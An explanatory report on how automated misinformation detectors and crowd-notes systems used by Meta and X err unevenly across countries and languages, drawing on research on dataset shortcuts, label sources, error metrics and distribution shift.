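# Automated misinformation detection in platform moderation: uneven error across countries and languages

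## What is an automated misinformation detector, and how are its errors counted?

An automated misinformation detector is software that predicts whether a text, a claim or a news source is false or unreliable. Misinformation here means false information, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023) surveys 248 papers on detection, the earliest from 2009. A common motive for this research is that people post far more than fact-checkers can read. The prediction is usually a score, and a platform can act on a high score by, for example, adding a warning label or sending the item to a human reviewer.

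In *Do All Good Actors Look The Same?*, Horne, Gruppi and Adalı (2020) trained a detector on articles from five reputable American outlets, among them NPR and USA Today, and five unreliable sites such as Infowars. It correctly classified 90.4% of other articles from the same ten publishers, but only 48.8% of articles from the Evening Standard, the BBC, the Guardian, the Independent and the Telegraph. All five British publishers had high marks for factual reporting from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run site that rates publishers, so every error was a reputable publisher's article marked as unreliable. The study is small, and the result depends on the detector's design. Other versions trained on the same American news were right on 41.3% to 75.5% of the British articles. Still, Britain ought to be an easy case for an American detector, since the two countries share a language.

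The country matters because a detector of this kind does not check an article against events. It has learned from its training data which features of writing go with which label, and many of those features, such as spelling, editing conventions, and the names of politicians and places, belong to one country's press. In another country the features change even where the standard of reporting does not, so the detector can flag true news as false. It can also make the opposite error. *News about Global North considered Truthful!* (2025) conjectures that a detector trained on news from richer countries would come to rely on words tied to those countries. It would find few of those words in news from the poorer regions that researchers group as the Global South, and would let much of the false news there pass as real. This conjecture is not a measurement, but it is a reason not to assume that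 a foreign detector will always err by flagging true news.

Wang, Zhang and Rajtmajer (2024), in *Monolingual and Multilingual Misinformation Detection for Low-Resource Languages*, found that 83% of language-processing papers on misinformation detection from 2016 to 2023 dealt with a single well-resourced language. They count English, Spanish, German, Japanese, French, Arabic and Mandarin as well-resourced.

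### Four families of detector

The detector in the British test was a news-veracity classifier, which sorts articles into reliable and unreliable by their style and wording. It takes the text of an article, returns a label or a score, and learns from thousands of labelled articles. Older classifiers reduce the text to a list of measurements. Horne and colleagues used 194, including measures of complexity, bias and emotional language, and passed them to a random forest, an algorithm that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Newer classifiers are language models trained first on a large amount of general text and then on the labelled articles.

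Unreliable news sources differ from reliable ones in ways a classifier can detect. *An Exploration of Unreliable News Classification in Brazil and The U.S* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2018) found that unreliable sources in both countries used simpler language and shorter texts, though with longer sentences. Classifiers using only writing style separated reliable from unreliable sources with 85% accuracy in the Brazilian data and 72% in the American data.

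But the method fails on false stories written in a news outlet's usual style. Xiao and Mayer showed this with a published neural-network classifier. It reached 99.5% accuracy on ISOT, a widely used collection of about 45,000 true and false articles, but only 52.1% on a collection about the Syrian war. They then took 100 recent stories each from Reuters and the New York Times and altered half of each set, changing names, negating verbs and rewriting statistics while leaving the style alone. Accuracy on both sets was about 50%, the same as random guessing.

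Much of this is due to the ISOT collection itself. All of its true articles come from Reuters, and Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the agency's name in 99.2% of them and in 0.04% of the false ones. A classifier given only each article's topic label, and none of its text, got a perfect score because the true and false articles share no topic labels. Removing these clues hardly fixed the problem, since the remaining differences in editorial style were enough to tell the articles apart. Classifiers that Verma trained on ISOT and then tested on LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims, ranked true and false claims little better than chance.

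Publisher-rating systems grade a whole website instead of an article. The input may be a sample of the site's articles, its web address, its hosting records, its page layout or the make-up of its audience. The system gives the site a reliability rating, which the operator can apply to everything the site publishes. These systems learn from published lists of good and bad publishers, such as the one Media Bias/Fact Check keeps. Rating publishers takes less work than rating articles because there are far fewer of them. However, the lists favour older and better-known outlets, so they leave out new local newspapers as well as new hoax sites. They also go out of date. Xiao and Mayer cite a survey of 283 misinformation sites whose median lifespan was four years.

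In claim matching, people judge whether claims are true, and software looks for posts that repeat them. The software compares a new post with a database of claims that fact-checkers have already judged, then either links the post to an earlier verdict or returns no link. To do this, it learns to recognise when differently worded sentences make the same claim. Under the scheme in Meta's *How fact-checking works*, for example, fact-checkers can rate an item False, Altered, Partly false, Missing context, Satire or True, and the first two ratings bring the most severe measures. If the platform copies a rating to a matched post, the measures for that rating also apply, even though no fact-checker has read the post.

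*Automated Fake News Detection using cross-checking with reliable sources* (2022) describes an early and very simple detector that compared tweets with those of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. It was right 70% of the time. One of its errors was to label as fake a true report that police had arrested the founders of Ben & Jerry's ice cream at the US Capitol. Matching can also miss misinformation. An older account from the Columbia Journalism Review, *five days of facebook fact checking*, reports that Facebook's algorithms labelled similar pieces of misinformation inconsistently, and that the campaign group Avaaz found small changes to a post were enough to evade them.

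Two claims are hardest to tell apart when they concern the same event. Russian missiles and drones damaged the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery in mid-June 2026, and AI-made images then spread the false story that the strike was staged (Euronews, *AI images falsely claim Kyiv monastery strike was staged*, 2026). A true post about the damage and a false post about the staging share a place, a date and most of their nouns. Facebook marked true posts about the damage as false, according to *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026) from the Australian public broadcaster SBS. Nataliia Shknieieva of Sydney received a notice that attributed the verdict to Meta's fact-checking partner. A person's mistake can lead to such a notice as easily as a faulty match can, so the case shows what a false flag looks like to a user but does not establish that software caused it.

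The fourth family consists of general-purpose language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The operator asks the model to judge a claim or an article, and the model returns a verdict in words, often with reasons. If a search engine or database first supplies documents, the model compares the claim with them, and the verdict depends heavily on what the search finds. Otherwise, the model relies on what it learned from its training text, which stops at some date. A model can also abstain, in which case the item may go to a person.

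Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, compared language models that had no evidence to consult with a classifier trained for the task, using a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The small 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.25, and the classifier scored 0.46. On a smaller sample, two models that work through a problem in intermediate steps did better than the classifier. DeepSeek Reasoner scored 0.52, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0.46 and the classifier 0.41. Much stronger models have since replaced all three language models, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The intermediate steps are more informative. They often referred to the reputations of publishers and people quoted in the article, so the models were partly rating sources from memory. The models would have little to draw on for a newspaper that rarely appeared in their training text.

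### Where the labels come from

All four families need examples whose truth someone has judged, for testing if not for training. Verhoeven and colleagues distinguish three levels at which people make these judgments.

Experts can label individual claims, whole articles or publishers. Claim-level labels are good, but they are slow and expensive to produce, the statement loses its context, and opinion and speculation have to be left out because nobody can verify them. Article-level labels preserve the context but are somewhat less precise, since a single verdict may cover many accurate statements and one blatant lie. With source-level labels, an expert rates a publisher and each of its articles inherits the rating. Verhoeven and colleagues used the ratings of 488 publishers to label 4.2 million articles in this way, which fact-checkers could not have done by hand.

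Source-level labels are less accurate than article-level ones, because an unreliable publisher also prints plenty of ordinary news. To see how well source-level labels hold for individual articles, Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles and asked whether each one, taken alone, broke common journalistic norms. They judged 30 likely or almost certainly not credible, and 26 of those came from publishers rated questionable or conspiratorial. This is fairly reassuring about articles from well-rated publishers, but less so about articles from the others, which may teach a classifier to treat accurate articles as false. Xiao and Mayer cite an earlier study that found source-level labels to be insufficient proxies for the truth of individual articles.

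The people who label the data also disagree with one another. PolitiFact has six grades from true to "pants on fire", and other collections have three or eleven, so a developer who wants a yes-or-no detector must decide whether "half-true" counts as misinformation. Xiao and Mayer cite a study of news about the 2016 US election in which the share of misinformation ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on which reference site supplied the labels. Labels can also be scarce in smaller languages. Wang and colleagues list collections of 220 items for Danish and 900 for Urdu, although one for Bangla has nearly 50,000.

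### Counting the errors

Once the labels exist, each prediction has one of four outcomes. The table uses invented numbers for a detector that has classified 100 articles, half of them false.

| | Detector flags the article | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article is false | 40 (correct flags) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Article is true | 5 (false positives) | 45 (correct passes) | 50 |

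A false positive is true or legitimate content that the detector treats as false, and a false negative is false content that it treats as true. Some researchers, such as Horne and colleagues, reverse this by counting "reliable" as the positive class, so their false positives are unreliable articles that the detector labels reliable.

The false positive rate is the share of true articles that the detector flags, here 5 of 50, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of false articles that it misses, here 10 of 50, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged articles that are false, here 40 of 45, or 89%. The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of wrong flags. A publisher can use the false positive rate to judge the risk that a true article will be flagged, while a reader can use precision to judge how far to trust a flag.

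Accuracy is the share of all 100 predictions that are correct, here 85%. Recall is the share of false articles that the detector catches, here 80%. F1, here 0.84, combines precision and recall into a kind of average that is low whenever either of them is low. It does not count the 45 true articles that passed correctly, and it changes with the proportion of false articles in the test, so F1 scores from two different collections are hard to compare.

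All of these figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the operator acts, as well as on the detector. If the operator of the imaginary detector raises the threshold, it might flag only 30 of the false articles and 1 of the true ones. The false positive rate would fall from 10% to 2% and the false negative rate would rise from 20% to 40%, with no change in the software. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the two errors do different kinds of damage: false negatives allow harm to spread, and false positives erode users' trust. The operator therefore has to decide whom to expose to error when setting the threshold, and test scores cannot settle that choice.

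*FNDaaS* (2022) describes a system that rates publishers without analyzing what their articles say. Given 100 websites that Media Bias/Fact Check had recently rated, it flagged 19 as fake news at a threshold of 0.5, and 14 of those flags were correct. Seven more sites scored just below the threshold, and six of them were also fake news sites. Lowering the threshold to include all seven would have raised the number of correct flags from 14 to 20 and the number of false positives from 5 to 6, so precision would have risen from 74% to 77%. With so few sites, the result could easily have been different.

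A threshold that suits one collection may also be wrong for the next. Verma trained a classifier on some topics in the ISOT collection, tested it on others, and saw F1 fall from 0.99 to 0.81. Most of the fall came from a change in the proportion of false articles, rather than from the classifier becoming worse at telling the two kinds of article apart. When Verma resampled the test articles to match a reference proportion, F1 rose to 0.94 at the same threshold.

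Accuracy on a balanced test set, one with equal numbers of true and false items, is a poor guide to errors on a platform. A single accuracy figure does not show whether the errors fell on true or false items, and platforms rarely have an even mixture of the two. About 70% of the papers in Xiao and Mayer's survey that report performance figures claim more than 80% accuracy on at least one task. But two teams in the survey that tried their website detectors on live data saw performance drop markedly, probably because most websites carry no news. The tweet-matching system had 70% accuracy, precision and recall on evenly balanced tweets, so it flagged about three in ten of the true ones. In a feed made up mostly of true tweets, its precision would be far lower.

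## Where do platforms use these tools today?

The harm a wrong flag does depends on how the platform acts on it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, publishes enough about its procedure to trace a post from the first automated score to the last penalty. It relies on independent fact-checking organisations outside the United States, but in 2025 it replaced them within the country with notes that users write.

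### One post on Facebook, step by step

Software first estimates how likely a post is to be misinformation. Meta says its technology can do this "in many countries" but does not list them. The signals include how people respond to the post, whether users report it as false and whether their comments express disbelief. PolitiFact also mentions how fast a post spreads and, during major news events, keywords. These signals come largely from the audience, whereas the classifiers in most research use only the text. The signals can still vary by country, because the software has to recognise disbelief in whatever language people comment in, and an audience that believes a false story gives few signs of disbelief.

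Meta's software may automatically show a post lower in Feed because of its score, temporarily, until a fact-checker reviews it. A true post with a high score would lose part of its audience, possibly in the first hours, when most people would have seen it.

Only a person can rate a post's accuracy. Meta works with more than 90 fact-checking organisations in over 60 languages, according to its *Our approach to misinformation*. Machine learning was the main way Meta found posts for them in 2018, according to its *Responding to The Guardian*, though fact-checkers also look for posts themselves. They do not rate everything in the queue. Under Meta's *Content that fact-checkers prioritise*, they focus on provably false claims that are spreading and consequential in the countries and languages they cover, and leave aside most opinion and the speech of politicians. A post in a language that no partner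 covers may therefore receive an automated score but no rating from a fact-checker.

If a fact-checker rates the Spanish post False, software then looks for identical or nearly identical posts and adds the fact-checker's notice to them. Meta generally does not add notices to posts that make a similar claim in different words, because a small change in phrasing can make a false claim true. This narrow claim matching should produce fewer wrong matches, but it misses reworded copies.

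The rating then determines what happens to the original post and its copies. Meta sharply reduces the reach of posts rated False or Altered, and reduces the reach of Partly False posts less. It adds a notice to Missing Context posts and stops recommending them. Under Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, an account that repeatedly posts False or Altered content has all its posts ranked lower in other people's feeds for 90 days. Pages, groups and websites that do this also lose the ability to advertise and earn money. One wrong verdict does limited harm to a small newspaper's page, but several could cut off its income from the platform.

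In practice, Meta has been slow to stop paying accounts that fact-checkers repeatedly rate false. The Social Science Research Council's *New Report* summarises an analysis of 290 Facebook pages that were each fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025. Meta had invited accounts with as many as 464 fact-checks to join a programme that pays for content, and some accounts collected 30 "false" ratings before Meta paused their contracts. Meta checks advertisements separately. Its *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under an EU code on disinformation, describes a 24-hour hold in which automated tools and people review each advertisement. Meta rejects those that nearly duplicate content fact-checkers have marked down.

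Meta removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, such as some false claims about vaccines, or that could interfere with voting. It does not remove a post merely because a fact-checker rated it false. Software can remove posts without a person, and it carried out 19.3 million of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Those figures cover every rule on the platform, and the report's list of reasons has no separate line for misinformation.

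The table lists reduced distribution separately. In the same six months, Facebook reduced the distribution of 8,982,386 items in the EU as fact-checked misinformation, and software handled 7,027,571 of them (78%) on its own. Users complained 207,579 times, and Meta lifted 9,303 of the restrictions, about 4.5% of the complaints. For posts restricted because of nudity, the rate was 56%. The low rate for misinformation is mildly reassuring about the matching software, but complaints amounted to only about 2% of the restrictions, and the totals do not separate complaints about a fact-checker's verdict from complaints about a wrong match. The table also has no row for posts that Meta restricted on a prediction alone, before any fact-checker saw them, which is where a detector's own false positives would appear.

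### The United States since 2025

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its American fact-checking programme with notes written by users, and it began testing them that March. Three weeks later the notes became public and the programme closed, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). On 9 September 2026 Meta started a test in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. People there can sign up to write notes, but the notes are not yet public, and fact-checkers continue their work. Nothing has changed in other countries, according to Meta's *Community Notes*, updated the same day. Meta wants notes to become its standard method but has set no date. Its Oversight Board has asked it to keep fact-checkers as well, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community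 Notes* (2026).

The two systems differ at almost every step.

| Step | Countries with fact-checking partners | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Finding posts | Software, user reports and fact-checkers | Contributors, sometimes after requests from other users |
| Verdict | One fact-checking organisation | Contributors who usually disagree |
| Copies | Software adds the notice | Software finds copies and contributors vote on adding the note |
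| Reach | Meta reduces it for False, Altered and Partly False posts | No change |
| Repeat offenders | 90 days of restrictions, including lost income | No penalty |
| Removal | For risk of physical harm or interference with voting | For the same reasons |

A mistaken note harms an American author much less than a mistaken rating harms a Spanish one, because the post keeps its reach and the author can ask a different group of contributors to review the note. But more false posts are likely to go unmarked under the notes system, and the available counts suggest this, though none is conclusive.

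By September 2026, Meta reported more than 1.4 million American contributors to Community Notes and over 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compared this with the 49,340,000 items that received a fact-check label in the EU during 2025. Mündges coordinates a European network of fact-checkers and is hardly neutral, but the EU figure comes from Meta. Mündges thinks the most likely reason for the gap is that software can copy a fact-check label to every duplicate at once, while each duplicate needs its own note. Meta's current rules do let contributors vote to extend a note to near-identical posts, but voting takes time that automatic labeling does not.

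A Meta spokesperson told Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, that on a given day the company now labels twice as many American posts with notes as it did with fact-checks. This is hard to reconcile with the European data, since Meta publishes about 240 notes a day and the EU total works out at about 135,000 labels a day. The two counts probably measure different things, and Mündges knew of no public data on the size of the old American programme.

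Mantzarlis also found that 3.0% of the Instagram posts debunked since April 2025 by the American bureau of the news agency AFP carried a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X, which has run crowd notes for longer. These figures reflect one agency's choice of stories, and Meta replied that its programme is young, but they suggest that volunteers are not working on the claims that professionals would pick. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examines 6,519 notes collected in the month before the American midterm elections, about a quarter of them on politics. Some notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had previously exempted from fact-checking, but many offered opinion or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

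The American change also affects readers in other countries. Meta shows notes only in countries where it has fully launched them, and it discourages fact-checkers from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country. As Mündges points out, a false story from an American publisher can therefore reach readers in Kenya or Poland without a note or a label.

### Why a note needs people who disagree

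On X and Meta's platforms, contributors write short notes on posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful or not. The software uses past ratings to work out which contributors tend to disagree, and it publishes a note only when people from both sides find it helpful, an approach X calls bridging.

Suppose 70 raters usually favour one party and 30 the other. Under majority rule, the 70 could attach a note to any post they disliked and block notes on their own side's posts. Bridging takes that power away, because 70 votes from one side are not enough. The reasoning is that when people who usually disagree both support a note, it is probably because the note is accurate and well sourced. Nobody involved has to be an expert, and the company does not have to decide what is true.

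Either side can block a note by withholding its votes. Mündges says that accurate notes on very popular false posts regularly fail for this reason, and that X publishes only about 10% of the notes people write. These failures happen in English, which has plenty of raters.

The method runs short of data in languages with few raters. Someone's past ratings show whom they disagree with only if they have rated enough notes, and Meta ignores a contributor's ratings until they have made ten. If six people rate notes in Nepali, the software may have too little history to divide them into sides, or all six may be on the same side. In either case, an accurate note stays hidden even if all six rate it helpful. Contributors who rarely see notes in their language also have few chances to build up a rating history, which prolongs the shortage.

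In *How X’s Community Notes Leave South Asians Disproportionately Exposed to Misinformation*, Bassett (2025) describes an analysis of all 1.85 million public notes on X, conducted by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, where Bassett is research director. Only 1,608 notes were in South Asian languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Tamil and Nepali. That is less than 0.1% of the total, although the region has about 5% of X's monthly users. Many of those users post in English, so a proportionate share of notes in these languages would be below 5%, but it is unlikely to be fifty times lower.

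X displayed only 37 of the 1,608 notes, about 2%. Raters marked notes in these languages as helpful about as often as English ones, so quality does not seem to be the main obstacle. Fewer than 40% passed the bridging test, against roughly 65% in other languages. Since only 2% were displayed, those percentages presumably cover just the notes that collected enough ratings to be tested, and most notes must have stalled before that. Bassett blames the shortage of raters who speak the languages and hold different views. People can be mobilised for a while, as the weekly number of notes rose twentyfold around the Indian general election of April to June 2024, but drafts then piled up when voters most needed them.

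The Latin American test will not show whether Meta can avoid this problem, because the sixteen countries share a language with hundreds of millions of speakers, which is close to the best case for finding raters. Notes are available in English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese, but not in Guaraní or Quechua, which millions of people in the test countries speak.

### Notes that software writes

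X began a pilot in July 2025 that lets AI chatbots draft notes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all the notes visible on X, according to figures from the publication Indicator that Mündges cites. An AI contributor does much of what a detector does, since it has to pick out misleading posts and explain what is wrong with them. Automated detection, with human raters checking its errors, has become a large part of a system that X presents as the work of its users.

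AI contributors could help with the shortage of notes in languages where few volunteers write them, but they do nothing for the shortage of raters. If drafts in Tamil are already waiting for ratings, a hundred more from a chatbot would mainly lengthen the queue. Bassett made a similar objection when the pilot began, and thought X should recruit raters in South Asian languages first. Mündges does not break down the 50.3% by language, so it is unclear from that figure whether AI contributors have narrowed or widened the gap between languages.

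### What Twitter did about false posts on the war in Ukraine

*Too Little, Too Late* (Shahi and Mejova, 2025) provides older evidence of how moderation worked across borders, using false posts about the Russian invasion of Ukraine on Twitter (now X). Shahi and Mejova gathered 7,702 articles published by 52 fact-checking websites between February 2022 and March 2023. They extracted the tweets these articles debunked and removed duplicates, leaving 575. They could match 500 of these, by 428 users, to a sample of retweets collected at the time. Twitter's counters showed 877,579 retweets for the 500.

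In May 2024, Shahi and Mejova checked the tweets they had studied and found that 84% were still available. Twitter had suspended 27 of the accounts and flagged one tweet as breaking its rules. Tweets from suspended accounts made up about 7% of the total, and users had deleted many of the other missing tweets themselves. The researchers cite an earlier study in which Facebook and Twitter had removed 8% to 15% of posts linking to Russian propaganda or untrustworthy sites.

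On Twitter, 90% of the false tweets hostile to Russia were still up, compared with 79% of those hostile to Ukraine. Shahi and Mejova suggest that a Western company may have been less inclined to act on falsehoods about an adversary. Their data cannot confirm that motive, because Twitter does not disclose why it suspends accounts, and a suspension may have had nothing to do with the false tweet.

Speed was the larger problem. In the Ukrainian data, the median tweet took 28 hours to collect 90% of its retweets, while the median fact-check appeared after six days. The average delay was 30 days because some checks came very late. Crowd notes are also slow to appear, taking 14 days on average on X, according to a complaint by LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers. That is shorter than the Ukrainian average, but the two averages come from different kinds of posts. Professionals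 and volunteers are both usually too late for the first copy of a false story. Automatic matching helps with later copies, but software prediction is the only step fast enough to act on the original.

The study gives limited evidence on uneven error because it shows what Twitter left up, but not which true tweets it may have wrongly restricted. It also cannot compare moderation between languages, since 71% of the tweets were in English, five were in Ukrainian and one was in Russian. This mix is partly because most of the fact-checkers were Western. The study does show a weakness in publisher-rating systems, because a system that trusted reputable sources would have let through tweets from many of these accounts. 39% of the accounts were verified at a time when Twitter still chose whom to verify, and the Kyiv Independent newspaper, the British Ministry of Defence and a satellite imaging company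 each appeared more than once.

### What the platforms do not publish

YouTube and TikTok describe their measures in reports under the EU code. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of researchers and fact-checkers, assessed what Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok reported for the first half of 2024 in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025). The assessment did not cover X. According to PulseZ's *From Promises to PR*, only Google, which owns YouTube, earned a "high" rating for supporting fact-checkers, while the others ranked "low" or "partial", and the platforms rarely explained how well their labels work. These ratings do not show which steps YouTube or TikTok automates, so their pipelines may differ from Meta's.

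Even Meta does not publish the precision or false positive rate of its misinformation predictions for any country or language. It also does not disclose the threshold at which it lowers a post in the feed, or how many true posts it has lowered while they waited for a fact-checker. Meta releases little data on its notes, too. X releases its archive, which made it possible to count the 37 South Asian notes. Meta's page shows only about 40 recent notes, so Mantzarlis had to collect the rest day by day from a data feed behind it.

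Meta publishes error figures by language for content moderation in general. In the EU in the first half of 2025, Facebook later restored 5.9% of the posts that its software had removed in Slovenian, 10.7% in English, 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. The figures cover removals under every rule, including those on nudity and spam, but not the reduced reach that follows a fact-check. The percentages also depend on how many people appeal. They show that Meta can break its errors down by language, but not whether its misinformation predictions err more often in Maltese than in Slovenian.

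Most of what is known about errors across borders comes from detectors that researchers built. Few studies show that platforms run the same software, and there is reason to expect differences. Horne and colleagues' American classifier, which misjudged the British press, used only the text of articles. Facebook's predictions also use readers' reports and comments, and for most posts that lose reach after a fact-check, a person has judged an almost identical post. These additions could correct some of the classifier's errors but could also introduce new ones, for instance when organised groups report true stories they dislike. Xiong and colleagues, who reviewed 215 papers on language models and the integrity of information on social media, list detection across languages among the critical gaps in research, so published work is a weak guide even to what is possible.

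A finding about a research classifier points to a risk for platforms that use similar methods. Measuring a platform's own error would take a random sample of posts with independent verdicts, plus the score the platform's software gave each post. Science Feedback (2026) drew 500 posts per platform and per country from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025, weighted by views, and had professional fact-checkers judge them. Only the platforms have the scores for those posts.

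## What must be true for a detector to work in a country it was not trained on?

A detector learns from labelled examples, so its test scores predict its performance elsewhere only if the news elsewhere resembles those examples. Statisticians state this condition exactly using a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of an item's text, x, and its label, y, which is true or false. They treat every labelled item as a random draw from this distribution and require the distribution to be the same in use as it was in training. If it is, the error rate on examples that the developer set aside is a fair estimate of the error rate on a platform. Otherwise, the detector may still work, but the test score is no evidence that it will.

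The data a detector sees in use never has exactly the same distribution as its training data, even in the country it was trained on, because the news changes over time. How much this matters depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

### Texts, proportions and labels

The texts can change, which statisticians call covariate shift, or a change in P(x). The training data for a detector built on American political news includes thousands of articles about Congress and perhaps none about a by-election in Kisumu, Kenya. A reader who knew both countries would judge the Kenyan article by the same standard as the American ones, so P(y|x), the probability of each label given the text, stays the same. But the detector has to extrapolate from whatever the Kenyan article shares with American news. Covariate shift is probably why Horne and colleagues' American classifier marked some British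 articles as unreliable.

The share of false items can also change, which is a change in P(y). The invented detector from the first section catches 80% of false articles and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. When half the articles were false, 89% of its flags were correct. Suppose that both rates stay the same in another country, but only 5% of articles there are false. Of 1,000 articles, the detector flags 40 of the 50 false ones and 95 of the 950 true ones. Precision falls to 40 in 135, or 30%, only because false articles are rarer.

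A change in the share of articles that are false is the easiest to correct, because Bayes' rule says how to adjust the score. If training used equal numbers of true and false articles, a well-calibrated score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that an article is false. Where only 5% of articles are false, those odds shrink by a factor of 19, and the same score means a probability of about 17%. The operator has to estimate that 5% by checking a random sample of news from the country, because the training data will not supply it. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of about 13,000 claims from 115 fact-checking organisations in which 95% are labelled misinformation, presumably because fact-checkers mostly write about claims they already doubt.

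Lastly, the same text can deserve a different label in another country, which is a change in P(y|x), or concept shift. "Sixteen-year-olds can vote in national elections" is true in Austria and false in India. A detector that receives only the sentence cannot be right in both countries, however many examples it has seen, because it would need to know which country the sentence is about.

Labels can also change when the facts have not, because the people who assign them change their minds. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues give the example of the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. For most of 2020, Western media widely dismissed it as a conspiracy theory. Early in 2021, after growing calls to take it seriously, fact-checkers quickly changed their position. A detector trained on the verdicts of 2020 would have kept flagging the claim. During the dispute, Facebook automatically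 labelled as misinformation a news article that criticised the World Health Organization, and corrected the label after the outlet complained of censorship.

A single reversal is weak evidence of how often verdicts change, and most probably never do. The argument about place is stronger, because fact-checkers in different countries choose different claims and use different scales, and some collections count satire as misinformation while others leave it out. Verhoeven and colleagues report that the builders of the 115-organisation collection used a separate classifier to translate the various verdicts into one set of labels. A detector trained on it therefore learns from labels that a program inferred from each organisation's verdicts. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues want developers to examine whose judgments they are automating, though they do not conclude that fact-checking is useless.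 Their demand is reasonable when the judgments will be applied outside the countries where they were made.

### Does style signal truth?

News-veracity classifiers also depend on the assumption that false articles are written differently from true ones. Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo tested this assumption on four general-purpose language models in *Too Good to Be True?* (2025). They collected 184 English articles, half of them true articles from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC and half false articles that fact-checking sites had debunked. They gave the models no outside evidence and told them to ignore anything they knew about the events and judge only coherence, argument, sensational language, citations and structure.

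All four models caught at least 94.6% of the false articles, but three did so partly because they flagged so many articles overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 42% of the true articles, and GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 flagged more than 60%. Llama 3.1 was right about 92.9% of all the articles, so the test does not show that style is worthless. But when asked to mark the false passages, Llama marked them closely enough in only 42% of the false articles, so it may have reached many of its correct verdicts for reasons other than the false content. When Gambarra and colleagues added more detailed instructions and examples, its accuracy fell to 79%.

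These models are old, and newer ones would probably flag fewer true articles. But a better model would not help with the altered Reuters stories that Xiao and Mayer used, in which the true and false versions had the same style.

The style that marks a text as suspicious also varies between collections. In *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection*, Janicka, Pszona and Wawer trained classifiers on four English collections. Performance fell by 20% when they applied a classifier to a different kind of news, and the features that identified false texts differed between kinds. If these features vary within one language, there is little reason to expect them to work on another country's press, where a serious national newspaper may use more emotional language than an American hoax site.

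### Learning the publisher instead of the falsehood

Source-level labels also assume that a publisher's rating fits its articles, which the first section showed is not always true. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reliable Daily Mail report about a lawsuit that was labelled unreliable because the newspaper had a low rating for factual reporting.

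The wrong labels follow the publisher, so they do more damage than random errors, which would tend to cancel out. A classifier can reduce its training error by identifying an article's publisher and remembering that publisher's label. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect with RoBERTa, a language model that was standard in such research at the time. When they divided the articles at random, so that the same publishers appeared in training and testing, it was 96.9% accurate. When they kept the publishers separate, accuracy averaged 80.4% over five runs, against 50% for guessing. The standard deviation between runs was about 12 points, so accuracy depended heavily on which publishers they held back. In a country whose press is missing from the training data, every publisher is new to the classifier.

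Whole datasets have similar quirks. FakeNewsNet takes many of its labels from a site that checked celebrity gossip. A simple model that counted the words in its headlines was about 78% accurate, and a much more powerful language model given the full articles reached only 81%. The words that most strongly predicted the label "unreliable" included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". A classifier trained on this dataset would be more likely to label a true story unreliable if it was about Brad Pitt.

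Hoy and Koulouri's *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models* tested whether classifiers trained on one collection of news articles also work on others about the same subject. The study used four collections of political news from around the 2016 American presidential election and trained 30 combinations of algorithm and text features on each. Classifiers trained on ISOT, whose true articles all come from Reuters, averaged 95% accuracy on ISOT and 52% on the other three collections. Those trained on Fake or Real averaged 86% on that collection and 52% on the others.

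Part of this fall may come from an error in the study. Classifiers trained on another of the four collections, from a competition on the website Kaggle, were right only 36% of the time on the other collections, which is worse than guessing. In the Kaggle collection, "Mr", "Ms" and "percent", words typical of newspaper prose, counted as signs of falsehood, so its true and false labels appear to have been swapped. If so, the two averages of 52% are also too low, because both include tests on the Kaggle articles.

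Hoy and Koulouri examined 100 articles from ISOT itself and found the same clue as Verma. The name "Reuters" was an important sign of truth in 52 of them.

Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) repeated the exercise with a single language model in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*. Trained on ISOT, the model had an F1 of 0.999 on ISOT, 0.354 on the Kaggle collection and 0.224 on FakeNewsNet. It classified only 28.5% of the FakeNewsNet articles correctly. Since roughly three-quarters of those articles are real, it must have labeled most of the real ones fake.

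### One website's ratings, applied worldwide

Much of this research relies on publisher ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website founded in 2015. The site counted 9,850 active sources in July 2026, according to its *About This Data*, and it also reports that a citation study found it in 372 scholarly papers, 263 of them on misinformation. Its popularity is understandable because it offers many ratings and gives reasons for them, and Verhoeven and colleagues cite several studies in which the ratings agree well with professional sources.

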